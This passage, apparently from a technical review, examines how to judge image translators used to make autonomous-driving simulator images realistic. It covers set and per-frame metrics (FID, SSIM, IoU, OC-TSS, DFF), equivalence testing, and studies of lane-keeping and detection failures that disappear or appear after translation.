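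Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and counted 18 that scored the realism of whole sets of images or videos, 15 that used structural similarity and 20 that reported the overlap between segmented regions.

### Scoring a whole set of images

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the best-known score for sets. An evaluator runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and records the network's internal features. The evaluator then reduces the real images to a mean $\mu_r$ and a covariance matrix $C_r$, does the same for the generated images, and computes

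$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first part compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary around those averages. Lower scores are better.

The formula does not compare each translated frame with its source, so shuffling the translated images and pairing each with the wrong simulator frame would not change the score.

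The score can even improve when the translator erases pedestrians. For a single feature that is 1 when an image contains a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If 20 percent of the simulator frames and 5 percent of the real photographs show a pedestrian, a faithful translator scores 0.056, while one that erases the pedestrian from three quarters of the simulator frames that show one scores a perfect 0.

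Something similar happens with Inception's more complex features. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, matched the mix of ImageNet classes in a generated set to the mix in the real set. FID fell substantially, although the images were no better.

FID can also miss content that has moved. *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) describes a test in which researchers shifted real photographs by random amounts and cropped them. FID stayed below 2, which they considered almost negligible. They counted this in FID's favour, since a shifted photograph is as realistic as the original. For a lane-keeping controller, though, a sideways shift is one of the worst errors.

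FID also needs many images. *Domain-knowledge Inspired Pseudo Supervision (DIPS) for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Models* (2023) gives 50,000 as the minimum for a reliable value. It also cites a case where the translator with the best FID did badly on the classification task it was meant for. According to *FLD+* (2024), even compressing or resizing the images can change the score considerably. FID is still a reasonable way to check whether a translator has learned the general look of a camera.

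### Comparing one frame with another

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images patch by patch. For patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical patches. It falls when their brightness or contrast differs, or when light and dark pixels are in different places.

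SSIM works well on the five-pixel road strip from the CycleGAN example. The faithful translation scores about 0.8 against its source, and the one that moves the lane line scores about −0.2. SSIM is less reliable when averaged over a whole image, because an error in a small area barely changes the average. In the pix2pix example, only about 2 percent of the usual 11 by 11 patches touch the thin lane line. A drop of 1 in all of those patches lowers the average by only 0.02, and a harmless change in the grain of the asphalt could easily lower it more.

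Comparing a translated frame with its source frame penalises the change of style that the translator is supposed to make. Comparing it with a real photograph avoids this, but requires a photograph of the same scene.

Segmentation avoids part of the problem by ignoring style. The evaluator runs a segmentation network on the translated frame and compares the result with the simulator's exact label map. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), which for the road class is the number of pixels that both maps label as road, divided by the number that at least one of them does. The score should drop a lot if the translated road bends the wrong way, but not if only the asphalt texture changes. It also depends on the segmentation network, which, like the controller, can make mistakes on translated images.

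### Do these scores predict what a driving network does?

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested this on their matched image pairs. For vehicle detection, they ran YOLOv3, an object detector, on the pairs from KITTI and virtual KITTI. For lane keeping, they trained DAVE-2 on 7,905 labelled photographs from a model car. They matched the 197 lane-keeping pairs by hand, so the two images in a pair may differ slightly in content.

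They trained CycleGAN for about two and a half hours per task and pix2pix for about 23, with pix2pix learning to generate photographs from label maps. They kept three versions, or checkpoints, of each translator, from roughly 10, 50 and 90 percent of the way through training. This gave them six translators per task, some of them deliberately poor. They then compared the networks' behaviour on simulated, translated and real images in three ways:

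| Measure | Vehicle detection (YOLOv3) | Lane keeping (DAVE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Missed, false and badly fitted vehicle boxes, taking their area into account | Squared difference from the recorded steering angle |
| Confidence | Average confidence over the detected vehicles | Spread of repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off |
| Attention error | Mismatch between the most influential image regions and the vehicles | Mismatch between those regions and the road |

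For vehicle detection, only the late CycleGAN checkpoint gave prediction errors statistically indistinguishable from those on real images. For lane keeping, the middle and late CycleGAN checkpoints and the middle pix2pix checkpoint met this standard for both prediction and attention errors. The late pix2pix checkpoint did not, so longer training does not reliably help. According to the study's summary, every translator reduced the gap in lane keeping, which is a weaker claim than matching the real images. No translator improved on the raw simulator images in confidence for either task.

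The image scores predicted these results poorly. FID's correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping but only 0.24 for vehicle detection. FID scores a whole set of images, giving one number per translator, so with six translators per task, these correlations are probably based on very few points. The 197 lane-keeping images are also far too few for a stable FID.

Scores for single images were no more consistent. When pix2pix translated images for vehicle detection, frames with higher structural similarity (SSIM) to the real photograph tended to have slightly larger prediction errors, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.26. Keeping only the frames with the highest SSIM would therefore have kept some of those with the largest errors.

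### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Lambertenghi and Stocco describe the errors for real and translated images as the same because paired t-tests showed no significant difference between them. These tests assume that the average difference is zero and check whether the data contradict that assumption. If the data don't, the difference may be zero, or it may be too small to detect with that number of images.

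A nonsignificant t-test doesn't rule out a bias large enough to change a test's verdict. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network steers an average of 0.01 radians further to the right on translated images than on the matching photographs, across 197 pairs, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval is −0.004 to 0.024 radians, which includes the 0.02-radian bias that changed the verdict in the lane-keeping model.

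To show equivalence, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference is harmless and show that the true difference is probably smaller. With a margin of ±0.02 radians, the usual test requires the whole 90 percent interval to lie inside the margin. Here that interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022, so the test fails. With 2,000 pairs and the same average difference, the interval would shrink to 0.006 to 0.014. The difference would then be clearly significant, but the images would count as equivalent for this purpose. Neighbouring frames of a drive are very similar, so 2,000 of them contain less information than 2,000 independent images, and the real intervals would be wider.

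Lambertenghi and Stocco also ran a power analysis, which estimates how often a test would detect a difference of a given size, and aimed for 80 percent. This makes their result more convincing than a p-value alone, but it is reassuring about driving only if a difference of that size would be harmless on the road.

Another weakness of the lane-keeping error as evidence of similar behaviour is that squaring removes the error's direction. A network that steers 0.02 radians too far left on every photograph and 0.02 radians too far right on every translation has the same error on both. In a driving test, the two sets of images would send the car to opposite sides of the lane.

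In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) set a limit in advance on how much adjusting synthetic images could reduce the agreement between a network's outputs on those images and its outputs on real ones. In pilot experiments, they lowered the agreement until a simple lane-keeping check became visibly worse, then set the permitted drop below that point. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.005 for a steering network and 0.010 for two segmentation networks. The test is one-sided, since it only rules out a loss of agreement, but the limit is directly connected to driving.

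*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a stricter follow-up, found that a similar adjustment made no significant difference on 96 image pairs. Because the confidence intervals were wide, the paper reported a null result at limited power rather than equivalence.

### A score for one class of object

Lambertenghi and Stocco propose measuring only the content that matters for the task. They fine-tuned SegFormer, a segmentation network trained on street scenes, on a few classes from their own images. Their first score, Targeted Semantic Segmentation (TSS), measures the difference over all of these classes. The second, OC-TSS, measures it over one class, "vehicle" for vehicle detection or "road" for lane keeping. A higher value means more of the class has changed.

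The paper describes comparing the original image with its translation. The lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) describe a comparison with a real-world image. If the pairs are well matched, the two comparisons should give similar values. For a simulated failure that nobody has photographed, only the comparison with the original is possible.

The table gives the range of correlations with prediction error across each translator's three checkpoints. A useful score should correlate negatively with error in the SSIM row and positively in the others.

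| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Squared pixel difference | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| General segmentation score | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| OC-TSS | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

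OC-TSS is the only score whose correlation with prediction error is in the right direction and above 0.1 in every case. It is mostly better because it is consistent, since plain pixel difference did about as well for lane keeping with CycleGAN. Restricting the score to one class also seems to matter, because the correlation for TSS was at most 0.26 for detection and 0.20 for lane keeping.

These correlations are still modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for. For OC-TSS, that is 2 to 32 percent of the variance in prediction error for detection, and 10 to 19 percent for lane keeping. The 2 percent is for the late CycleGAN checkpoint, the only detection translator whose errors the researchers could not distinguish from real ones. Perhaps its translations all kept the vehicles about equally well, so the scores varied too little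 to predict the errors. The score was therefore least informative for the translator an engineer would choose.

OC-TSS did not work as a measure of attention error. In vehicle detection, its six correlations with attention error were all negative, between −0.08 and −0.24, so frames with more altered vehicles tended to have slightly lower attention errors. In lane keeping, the correlation for the late pix2pix checkpoint was −0.45.

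An engineer also can't tell from a correlation over ordinary frames how many bad frames a filter would let through. To find out, someone would have to set a threshold and count the harmful translations the filter accepts, ideally on frames from failures. Baresi and colleagues compared their semantic filter with human judgement, but in his 2026 slides Stocco still concludes that current image metrics align poorly with the behaviour of driving software, and calls for metrics that use more knowledge of the task.

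### What a road-shape check misses

Even a perfect segmentation network would miss some changes that matter. In Lambertenghi and Stocco's lane-keeping classes, "road" includes the central and outer lanes. If the translator removes a faded centre line or repaints it as a solid one, the region labelled as road can stay the same. The score can also miss changes to cracks, puddles and patches of glare, because they are labelled as road too.

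Small objects barely affect the road IoU. If the translator erases a traffic cone that hides 100 pixels of a 20,000-pixel road and paints asphalt over it, the IoU is still 0.995. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement is outside the road class, so replacing them with more pavement doesn't change the IoU.

Large shifts can also pass an IoU check. If the translator moves a 7-metre-wide road 0.4 m to the side, the old and new roads overlap for 6.6 m and together cover 7.4 m, giving an IoU of about 0.89. In a 2025 study, Safaei and colleagues accepted segmentation outputs with an IoU of at least 0.7, a common sort of cut-off for judging a segmentation network. The shifted road would pass, even though the shift was enough to change a verdict in the lane-keeping model.

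A segmentation map is also unlikely to reveal faint signals like those CycleGAN encoded in maps, because the segmentation network and the controller may be sensitive to different patterns. Rerunning the controller with added noise is a better test for these signals.

A check that compares each frame only with its own source cannot detect timing errors. If translated frames reach the controller a tenth of a second late, a car at 10 m/s travels a metre before the controller can react to what they show, yet every frame would still get a perfect score. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change whether a test near a braking threshold passes.

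Engineers can easily narrow some of these gaps. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so they can check each object separately, for example by testing whether an independent detector still finds the cone where it should be. They can also check lane lines separately by giving them their own class and measuring their position, in pixels or metres, instead of their area.

### Scoring video

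The standard set-level score for video, Fréchet Video Distance, applies FID's formula to features of short clips. It can penalise flicker and unnatural motion, but like FID, it doesn't compare a clip with its source.

NVIDIA's 2026 score for missing and invented road users is closer to what a failure test needs, since it compares each video with the scene it was supposed to show. But it counts objects, so it doesn't directly measure whether the lane is in the right place from one frame to the next. An engineer could measure that by tracking the lane's edges in the translated video and comparing their movement with the simulator's.

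Another approach is to let the system drive and score how it does. Jannussi and Carste ran the same driving model three times each in reality, in CARLA and in their reconstructed camera views. They compared the paths using Fréchet distance, which here is roughly the largest gap between two paths followed in order. They also measured how often the car left its corridor and how much the steering jittered. Jitter is worth measuring for translated video because flicker would probably increase it. These scores combine the effects of the images, the physics and the controller, so a bad score alone is not enough to conclude that the image content is at fault.

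### Using the controller to judge the images

If a matching photograph exists, an engineer can test whether a translated frame preserves the information a controller needs by running the controller on both images and comparing the outputs. However, the outputs can agree even when the translated frame has lost some of that information.

In a 2026 study, Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion generators to produce synthetic versions of KITTI scenes. Three failed badly, producing images with a structural similarity to their targets of about 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the baseline. Yet when a network marked the drivable area, the output of one of these three matched real images best, with an average IoU of 0.58 against 0.38 for the baseline.

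Their answer is to compare the evidence behind the outputs. For each image, they search for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and record where in the image the change occurs. This gives a map $M$ of the regions that the output depends on. They average each map onto a 16 by 16 grid and compute

$$\text{DFF} = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{p=1}^{256} \left(M(x_r)_p - M(x_s)_p\right)^2,$$

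where $x_r$ is the real image, $x_s$ the synthetic one and $p$ a cell of the grid. DFF stands for decisive-feature fidelity, and a lower value means that the network relied on more similar parts of the two images.

To check that this works, they trained one copy of a steering network to get the answer from a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original network's outputs equally well. The map for the first copy concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its DFF relative to the original network was about twice the second copy's. At least for steering, the method can detect a network that gives correct outputs by using the wrong part of the image.

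Across 96 scenes, ten generators and three networks, Safaei and colleagues found that in 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8 percent), the image and output looked faithful but the network's evidence had shifted. That is only slightly more than the 13.5 percent expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The count mainly shows that similar images and outputs are a very weak indicator of whether the network used similar evidence.

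The maps are less certain than they appear in the formula. When the researchers computed them with a second method, the scores from the two methods agreed well for the drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For lane keeping, a frame could therefore pass with one method and fail with the other. The researchers recommend investigating a high DFF but do not accept a low one as proof of safety. They tested only separate images, so the results don't cover timing or driving.

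A more basic problem with using the tested controller is that its faults become part of the measurement. Suppose a controller has never learned to react to pedestrians, and the translator erases one. The controller's output stays the same, and so does the evidence it relies on. The translation would get a perfect result on both scores because of the fault the test is supposed to find.

The circularity gets worse when there is no matching photograph. An engineer might keep only the translated frames for which the controller gives the same output as it does for the untranslated ones. This would discard frames in which translation corrected a false alarm, as well as frames in which it hid a real failure.

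The controller's response is still worth measuring, as long as engineers don't use it to decide which failures count. They can use it on ordinary scenes with matching photographs to choose a translator and set the thresholds, then leave both unchanged once they start translating failures. To check the content of translated failures, they should use the simulator's labels and a separate network, neither of which shares the controller's training.

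## Failures that disappear after translation

If a controller drives off the road on 60 of 100 simulated roads, but on only 40 after a translator redraws its images, the translator may have removed 20 false alarms. It may instead have hidden 20 failures that the real car would have had, or removed 30 failures of either kind and caused 10 new ones. The failure count is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which one occurred. NVIDIA's robot test had this problem, since almost as many new failures appeared as old ones disappeared.

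### Four networks on one hundred roads

Amini and Nejati ran the most direct test of how translators affect lane-keeping failures. They trained four networks (Autumn, Chauffeur, DAVE-2 and Epoch) on labelled images from the Udacity Jungle dataset, then tested them on 100 random roads in BeamNG, each a curve through four random points. The roads had two lanes and ran through green countryside without other vehicles, buildings or pedestrians, to match the training images. The car drove at 30 km/h. Each network drove every road once with raw images and once with each of three translators (SAEVAE, CycleGAN and neural style transfer), for a total of 1,600 runs.

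These are the average numbers of departures per road, with at least half of the car outside the lane:

| Network | No translator | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| DAVE-2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

SAEVAE lowered all four averages, by 24 to 40 percent. CycleGAN did equally well for Autumn and Epoch, helped Chauffeur a little and made almost no difference to DAVE-2. Style transfer helped only Epoch.

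For each drive, Amini and Nejati also averaged the lane's width minus the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so a higher value is better. With SAEVAE, this average rose from 1.18 to 2.13 for Autumn but only from 1.60 to 1.62 for DAVE-2, even though DAVE-2's departures fell by a quarter. The paper claims that translators reduce the frequency and severity of failures by up to 80 percent. That figure seems to come from Autumn's result on this measure, whereas the largest drop in departures was 40 percent.

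The averages also count lane departures rather than failed roads, and a car can leave the lane several times on one road. Chauffeur had 247 departures over the 100 roads without a translator and 147 with SAEVAE. If a car left the lane twice on every road without translation and once with it, the average would halve, but every road would still count as a failure.

For Epoch, the drop from 1.91 to 1.37 was not statistically significant (p = 0.8). The effect size here is the chance that a randomly chosen SAEVAE run has more departures than a randomly chosen raw run, counting ties as half. For Epoch it was 51 percent, so the lower average probably comes from a small number of roads with many departures. Even for Chauffeur, where the difference was significant, it was 43 percent, which is fairly close to the 50 percent that would mean neither kind of run tends to have more departures.

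SAEVAE was also the fastest translator, at 0.05 seconds per image. With it, each simulated second took 2.11 seconds to compute, 0.17 seconds more than without a translator. If these timings are comparable, only about three images were translated per simulated second (0.17 / 0.05), and the timings for CycleGAN and style transfer give about the same figure. At 30 km/h, a car travels 2 to 3 metres between images at that rate. Such infrequent steering updates could by themselves cause some departures, which no translator would prevent.

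### Do the translated tests still reveal faults?

Amini and Nejati tested whether a translator might hide faults. They concluded that translation preserves the test images' ability to reveal faults in most cases, and that their own translator often improves it. Their evidence comes from a fixed set of 8,563 BeamNG images, before and after translation, not from the driving runs.

To estimate the number of faults, the researchers fed the images to each network and clustered its internal activations. This method comes from earlier work on images that cause errors. If two such images produce similar activations, they probably expose the same fault, so each cluster should correspond to one fault. With SAEVAE, the number of clusters rose from 2 to 83 for Autumn, from 2 to 82 for Chauffeur, from 2 to 104 for DAVE-2 and from 15 to 50 for Epoch.

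The clustering seems to have included all the images, even those the networks handled well. The image set for this step is listed as unlabelled, and errors can't be identified without labels. A network that steered perfectly could still produce 83 clusters, for example because it responds differently to different kinds of bend.

The rise in clusters may even be a sign that the translator works well. A network that reacts to nearly all raw frames in one of two ways might start to respond differently to different road shapes once the images look familiar. That would justify more trust in the translated test, but it wouldn't show that the test still finds the faults the raw images exposed. If each cluster counted as a separate fault, SAEVAE would have exposed about 40 times as many faults in Autumn, even though Autumn left the lane 24 percent less often.

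Another measure, surprise coverage, is the share of test images whose activations lie unusually far from those of the training images. CycleGAN lowered it by 96 percentage points for DAVE-2, from nearly all raw images to almost none after translation. Amini and Nejati count this as a loss of test quality, but even a perfect translator would do badly on this measure, because translation is meant to make simulator images less surprising.

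For DAVE-2, neither measure follows the driving results:

| Translator | Change in surprise coverage | Clusters | Departures per road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 1.74 |
| SAEVAE | About the same | 104 | 1.31 |
| CycleGAN | Down 96 points | 82 | 1.76 |
| Style transfer | About the same | 2 | 2.11 |

DAVE-2 drove no better with CycleGAN, which made almost all the images familiar to it, but drove better with SAEVAE, which left almost all of them surprising. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that unfamiliar images cause failures and translation fixes them. Perhaps the distance between activations is a poor measure of the unfamiliarity that affects steering. CycleGAN may also have corrected the overall look while moving or blurring something that DAVE-2 needed, so that new failures replaced the old ones. The averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

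All three translators preserved the variety of the test images by one measure. But by another, based on how widely the images' features spread, variety in the lane-keeping set fell by 33 percent with SAEVAE, 24 percent with CycleGAN and 11 percent with style transfer. The spread would shrink if a translator turned unusual scenes into ordinary ones, but it would also shrink if the translator only made the grass look more uniform.

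### Were they false alarms?

Steering errors on fixed images are better evidence than the clusters that SAEVAE removed false alarms. The networks' average error was 0.245 on Udacity test images and 0.522 on raw BeamNG images. Translating the BeamNG images with SAEVAE reduced the error to 0.364, and CycleGAN reduced it to 0.469, while style transfer left it at 0.522. The correct angles for the BeamNG images came from the simulator's driver, which follows the road as the simulator built it. If SAEVAE had redrawn sharp bends as gentle ones, the networks would have steered too little for the original bends and the error should have risen.

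The driving runs have similar protection, because the simulator checks departures against the original road. If the translator straightens a bend, a car that follows the translated image will leave the original road, so this error tends to cause lane-keeping failures, not hide them. Hiding a failure would take a more specific error, such as drawing a crisp lane line where the real camera would see a worn one, or shifting the car's apparent position sideways just enough to cancel the network's own drift. The BeamNG roads had no traffic to erase, and SAEVAE's training loss directly penalises moving a line. Hidden failures remain possible for this translator on these roads, but false alarms seem the more likely explanation for most of the drop.

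The correlation between steering errors and lane departures also supports this for Chauffeur. Amini and Nejati compared each network's steering error on the images from a road with its number of departures there. With SAEVAE, Chauffeur's average correlation rose by 1.32. Since correlations run from −1 to 1, it must have been −0.32 or lower before translation and at least 0.32 after it. Without the translator, Chauffeur tended to leave the lane less often on roads where it steered worse, which makes little sense. With SAEVAE, it tended to leave the lane more often on such roads, as expected. For DAVE-2, however, the correlation fell slightly, by 0.10.

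The most basic of several gaps in the case is that the "real" Jungle images come from the Udacity simulator, so there was no physical car whose failures could serve as the reference. The closest substitute would be to rebuild the 100 roads in Udacity and check whether the networks also drive off them there.

The object-detection experiment did use real photographs, from KITTI, but its detector hardly worked. Its mAP50, a standard detection accuracy score from 0 to 1, was 0.0143 on real images, 0.0065 on raw simulator images and 0.0079 with SAEVAE. Because the detector found almost no cars, the experiment can't show whether translation preserves them.

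SAEVAE also had an advantage in the test of how closely the translated images resembled the training images. Amini and Nejati measured this by how well a variational autoencoder trained on the "real" images could reconstruct the translated ones, and SAEVAE is trained to minimise this kind of reconstruction error.

The researchers defend their study partly by arguing that the comparison was fair. They used the same data for all the translators, trained five copies each of SAEVAE and CycleGAN, and kept the copy with the lowest validation loss rather than the one on which the driving networks performed best. They also point out that these networks are common benchmarks and that NVIDIA has used DAVE-2 on real roads.

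Every image in the manual inspection passed, and this is the evidence offered against the worry about damaged images. But the inspection did not cover the frames from the 1,200 translated drives, which include views from a car that is already half out of its lane.

Chance is another possible explanation, since each network drove each road only once per condition. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran identical tests ten times and counted those that passed in some runs and failed in others. In the BeamNG framework that the translator study later used, only 9 of 1,000 roads gave such mixed results. That is reassuring, but these tests used BeamNG's built-in driver, and a neural network may be less consistent. In the CARLA simulator, the lane-keeping verdict changed between runs in 12 of 1,000 tests with Pylot,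 a system made of separate modules, and in 40 of 100 with Transfuser, a single network that drives from sensor data.

Flaky tests are especially misleading if engineers rerun only the failures. Some will pass the second time regardless of the translator, and engineers won't see whether any test that originally passed would now fail. Amini and Nejati avoided this by running all 100 roads in every condition.

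### Better driving without a better match

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, also found that networks drove better with images translated by CycleGAN. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch once on raw simulator images and once on images translated to look like those from a small physical car. They tested the networks on 25 roads in a digital twin, a simulator built to copy that car. The average success rate was 69 percent with raw images and 95 percent with translated ones. They treat this as implicit evidence that CycleGAN keeps the features needed for steering.

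They also generated roads in BeamNG and Udacity, sorted them by the number and sharpness of their bends, and compared how often each network failed on each kind of road in these simulators and in the twin. The correlation between DAVE-2's failure rates in BeamNG and in the twin was 0.650 with raw images and 0.391 with translated ones. Translated images gave a lower correlation in five of the six combinations of network and simulator, and a higher one only for Epoch in Udacity.

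The researchers retrained the networks, and the twin was itself a simulator that used translated images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of translation. Failures were also rarer after translation, which can lower a correlation even if the simulators agree just as well. Still, driving improved without better agreement between the simulators about which roads were difficult.

The miniature-vehicle study from September 2026, *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, comes closer to a physical comparison. It reports a drop in route error from 28.0 to 13.1 cm for a controller trained on real images but driving in a digital twin. The obvious benchmark is how far the real car strayed from the same routes with the same controller.

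The paper doesn't clearly show how much of the twin's excess error translation removed. On the physical track, a compact network trained on real images had an average error of 6.1 cm over three of the four routes, compared with 4.7 cm for human drivers. But the study trained two networks on real images alone, and the paper doesn't specify which one the researchers used to compare translators, or on which routes. If they used the compact network on the same three routes, translation removed about two thirds of the excess error. If they used the larger network, the text gives no matching physical average. Either way, average distances don't show whether any particular failure disappeared.

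An experiment with the twin's camera shows why a lower driving error is weak evidence of realism. The average error was 35.6 cm with a 58-degree lens, set to match the real camera, and 3.3 cm with a 120-degree lens. The wider lens made the twin less like the real car, yet the twin's error was lower than that of either the real car or the human drivers.

### A record for each scenario

Engineers have to follow each scenario separately to find out which failures were false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report every combination of pass and fail, with borderline scenarios kept apart from routine ones. Such data is scarce, as only 8 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They also point out that an improvement over the untreated simulation doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable.

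For a translator, the record needs raw, translated and physical results for the same controller:

| Entry | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Road, starting state, software versions and random seeds | Comparing runs of different scenarios |
| Number of failures in ten raw runs and ten translated runs | Crediting the translator with a chance pass |
| Place, side and largest cross-track error of each departure | Treating a new failure as the old one |
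| Lane and object positions before and after translation | Overlooking a moved line or an erased obstacle |
| Parts of the image that the controller relied on | Assuming that the same verdict has the same cause |
| Result of repeated physical runs, for a random sample | Mistaking a hidden failure for a false alarm |

The entry on what the controller relied on is the hardest to fill in. One method, from Safaei and colleagues, is to add up the evidence behind a network's output by type of object, such as road, vegetation or sky. If a controller relied mainly on the road before translation and on the sky afterwards, a matching verdict would be suspect. The method can suggest where to look but can't establish the cause of a departure.

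The simulated part of the record is feasible to collect. In the BeamNG framework, a run took about a minute on average, so ten untranslated runs on each of 100 roads would take about 17 hours per network. Based on Amini and Nejati's timings, the same number of translated runs would take about 18 hours with SAEVAE, 23 with CycleGAN and almost seven days with style transfer. Engineers could save time by repeating only the tests likely to be flaky. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that identified such tests from a single run, with F1 scores of 82 to 96 percent (F1 reflects both missed cases and false positives).

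The number of physical runs limits how precisely a team can estimate the share of hidden failures. Suppose 200 failures disappear reliably after translation, and the team can try only ten of them, chosen at random, on the real car. If the car fails in three, the share of hidden failures among the 200 could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If it passes all ten, the share could still be as high as 31 percent.

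The sample should also include failures that remained after translation. If the real car fails in most of those but in few of the ones that disappeared, the translator is separating real failures from false alarms. If the car fails equally often in both groups, the translator is shortening the list of failures without separating the real ones from the false alarms.

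## Failures that appear after translation

Amini and Nejati's translators made simulator images look more like the networks' training data, and lane departures mostly fell. Baresi and colleagues instead translated simulator images into other weather, seasons and places, which mostly made them look less like the training data, and counted the failures that appeared. They wanted to cover more of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to drive. The Udacity simulator offers different times of day and three kinds of weather (rain, snow and fog), and adding another condition by hand takes a lot of expert work. But a diffusion model can turn the same landscape into a desert from a short text prompt.

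The experiment therefore tests whether changing how the scene looks makes a network fail. It doesn't directly test whether the network would fail in a real desert, because no physical car drove in any of these conditions. Each new failure could be a weakness in the network that didn't show up in the simulator's own images, or a false alarm that the translator caused.

### Nine conditions, three editing methods and four networks

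Baresi and colleagues listed 52 conditions that should not require different steering. They left out snow and rain because these affect the tyres' grip, and image translation can't change the simulator's physics. They kept winter, so a translated road may have looked icy while the car gripped it as if it were dry.

They chose nine of the 52 by measuring how badly a variational autoencoder, trained on the same data as the networks, reconstructed the translated images. Sunny, summer and afternoon images were closest to the training data. Autumn, desert and winter images were in between, and dust storm, forest and night images were furthest away.

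Three methods produced each condition: instruction editing, inpainting (which leaves the road pixels unchanged), and inpainting with refinement. The semantic filter scored the road area with OC-TSS and discarded anything below 0.9. In this version of the score, 1 means identical. The distilled CycleGAN students then translated the frames during the drives.

Four lane-keeping networks drove in the Udacity simulator. Three of them, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. The fourth is a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the image. Each network drove 2,000 simulation steps for every combination of condition and method, which makes 108 runs.

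### Six hundred failures

The networks left the lane 519 times and collided with something 81 times. The counts below combine both kinds of failure, and each cell in the first three rows covers 12 runs:

| Conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, summer, afternoon | 35 | 12 | 22 |
| Autumn, desert, winter | 124 | 24 | 20 |
| Dust storm, forest, night | 252 | 61 | 50 |
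| All nine | 411 | 97 | 92 |

In the simulator's own conditions, the same networks failed 31 times. Baresi and colleagues describe the 600 failures as 20 times more, but they don't state how many runs produced the 31. The 108 translated runs averaged 5.6 failures each. If there were also 108 runs in the simulator's conditions, they averaged 0.3, and the factor of 20 is fair. But if each network drove once each at night and in rain, snow and fog, there were only 16 runs, averaging 1.9 failures each. Translation would then have tripled the failure rate, and inpainting's rate of 2.7 failures per run would be only slightly higher than the rate in the simulator's own conditions.

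For instruction editing in the least familiar conditions, the increase in failures is too large to be explained by a difference in the number of runs. Epoch failed 80 times in three runs in these conditions, in 35 of the track's 40 sectors. It failed five times, in four sectors, across all of the simulator's own conditions, which probably took at least three runs in total.

Translation sometimes improved lane keeping. With inpainting and refinement, DAVE-2 stayed closer to the centre of the lane than in the ordinary simulator, by 25 percent in the familiar conditions and 4 percent in the least familiar ones. Smooth steering was not a sign of good driving. The convolutional networks generally steered more smoothly on translated images, but Epoch's steering was smoothest in the group of runs where it failed most, perhaps because it had stopped reacting to the road. The transformer's steering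 became jerkier as the conditions became less familiar, at least with instruction editing. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the transformer is more sensitive to such changes because it uses the whole image.

They also retrained the networks on a mixture of original and translated images. Failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35.2 percent on average, and by up to 81.7 percent in some cases, such as fog. This suggests the translated images contain something useful. But as with NeuralSRender, gains from training are weak evidence about individual images, and the paper reports no comparison with networks given the same extra training on only the original images.

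### Red lights in CARLA

A smaller experiment used InterFuser, which combines three camera views with LiDAR and is one of the highest-scoring systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. InterFuser drove ten scenarios in one simulated town. The researchers translated the camera images into the same nine conditions and left the LiDAR data unchanged. They used inpainting to protect traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians as well as the road, and the filter checked each of these classes.

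InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles when it drove on translated images, and did neither without translation. It also completed less of its routes, averaging 77.6 percent with translation and 84.3 percent without. Even without translation, it got stuck in traffic in some runs, and in one of them it completed only 13.2 percent of the route.

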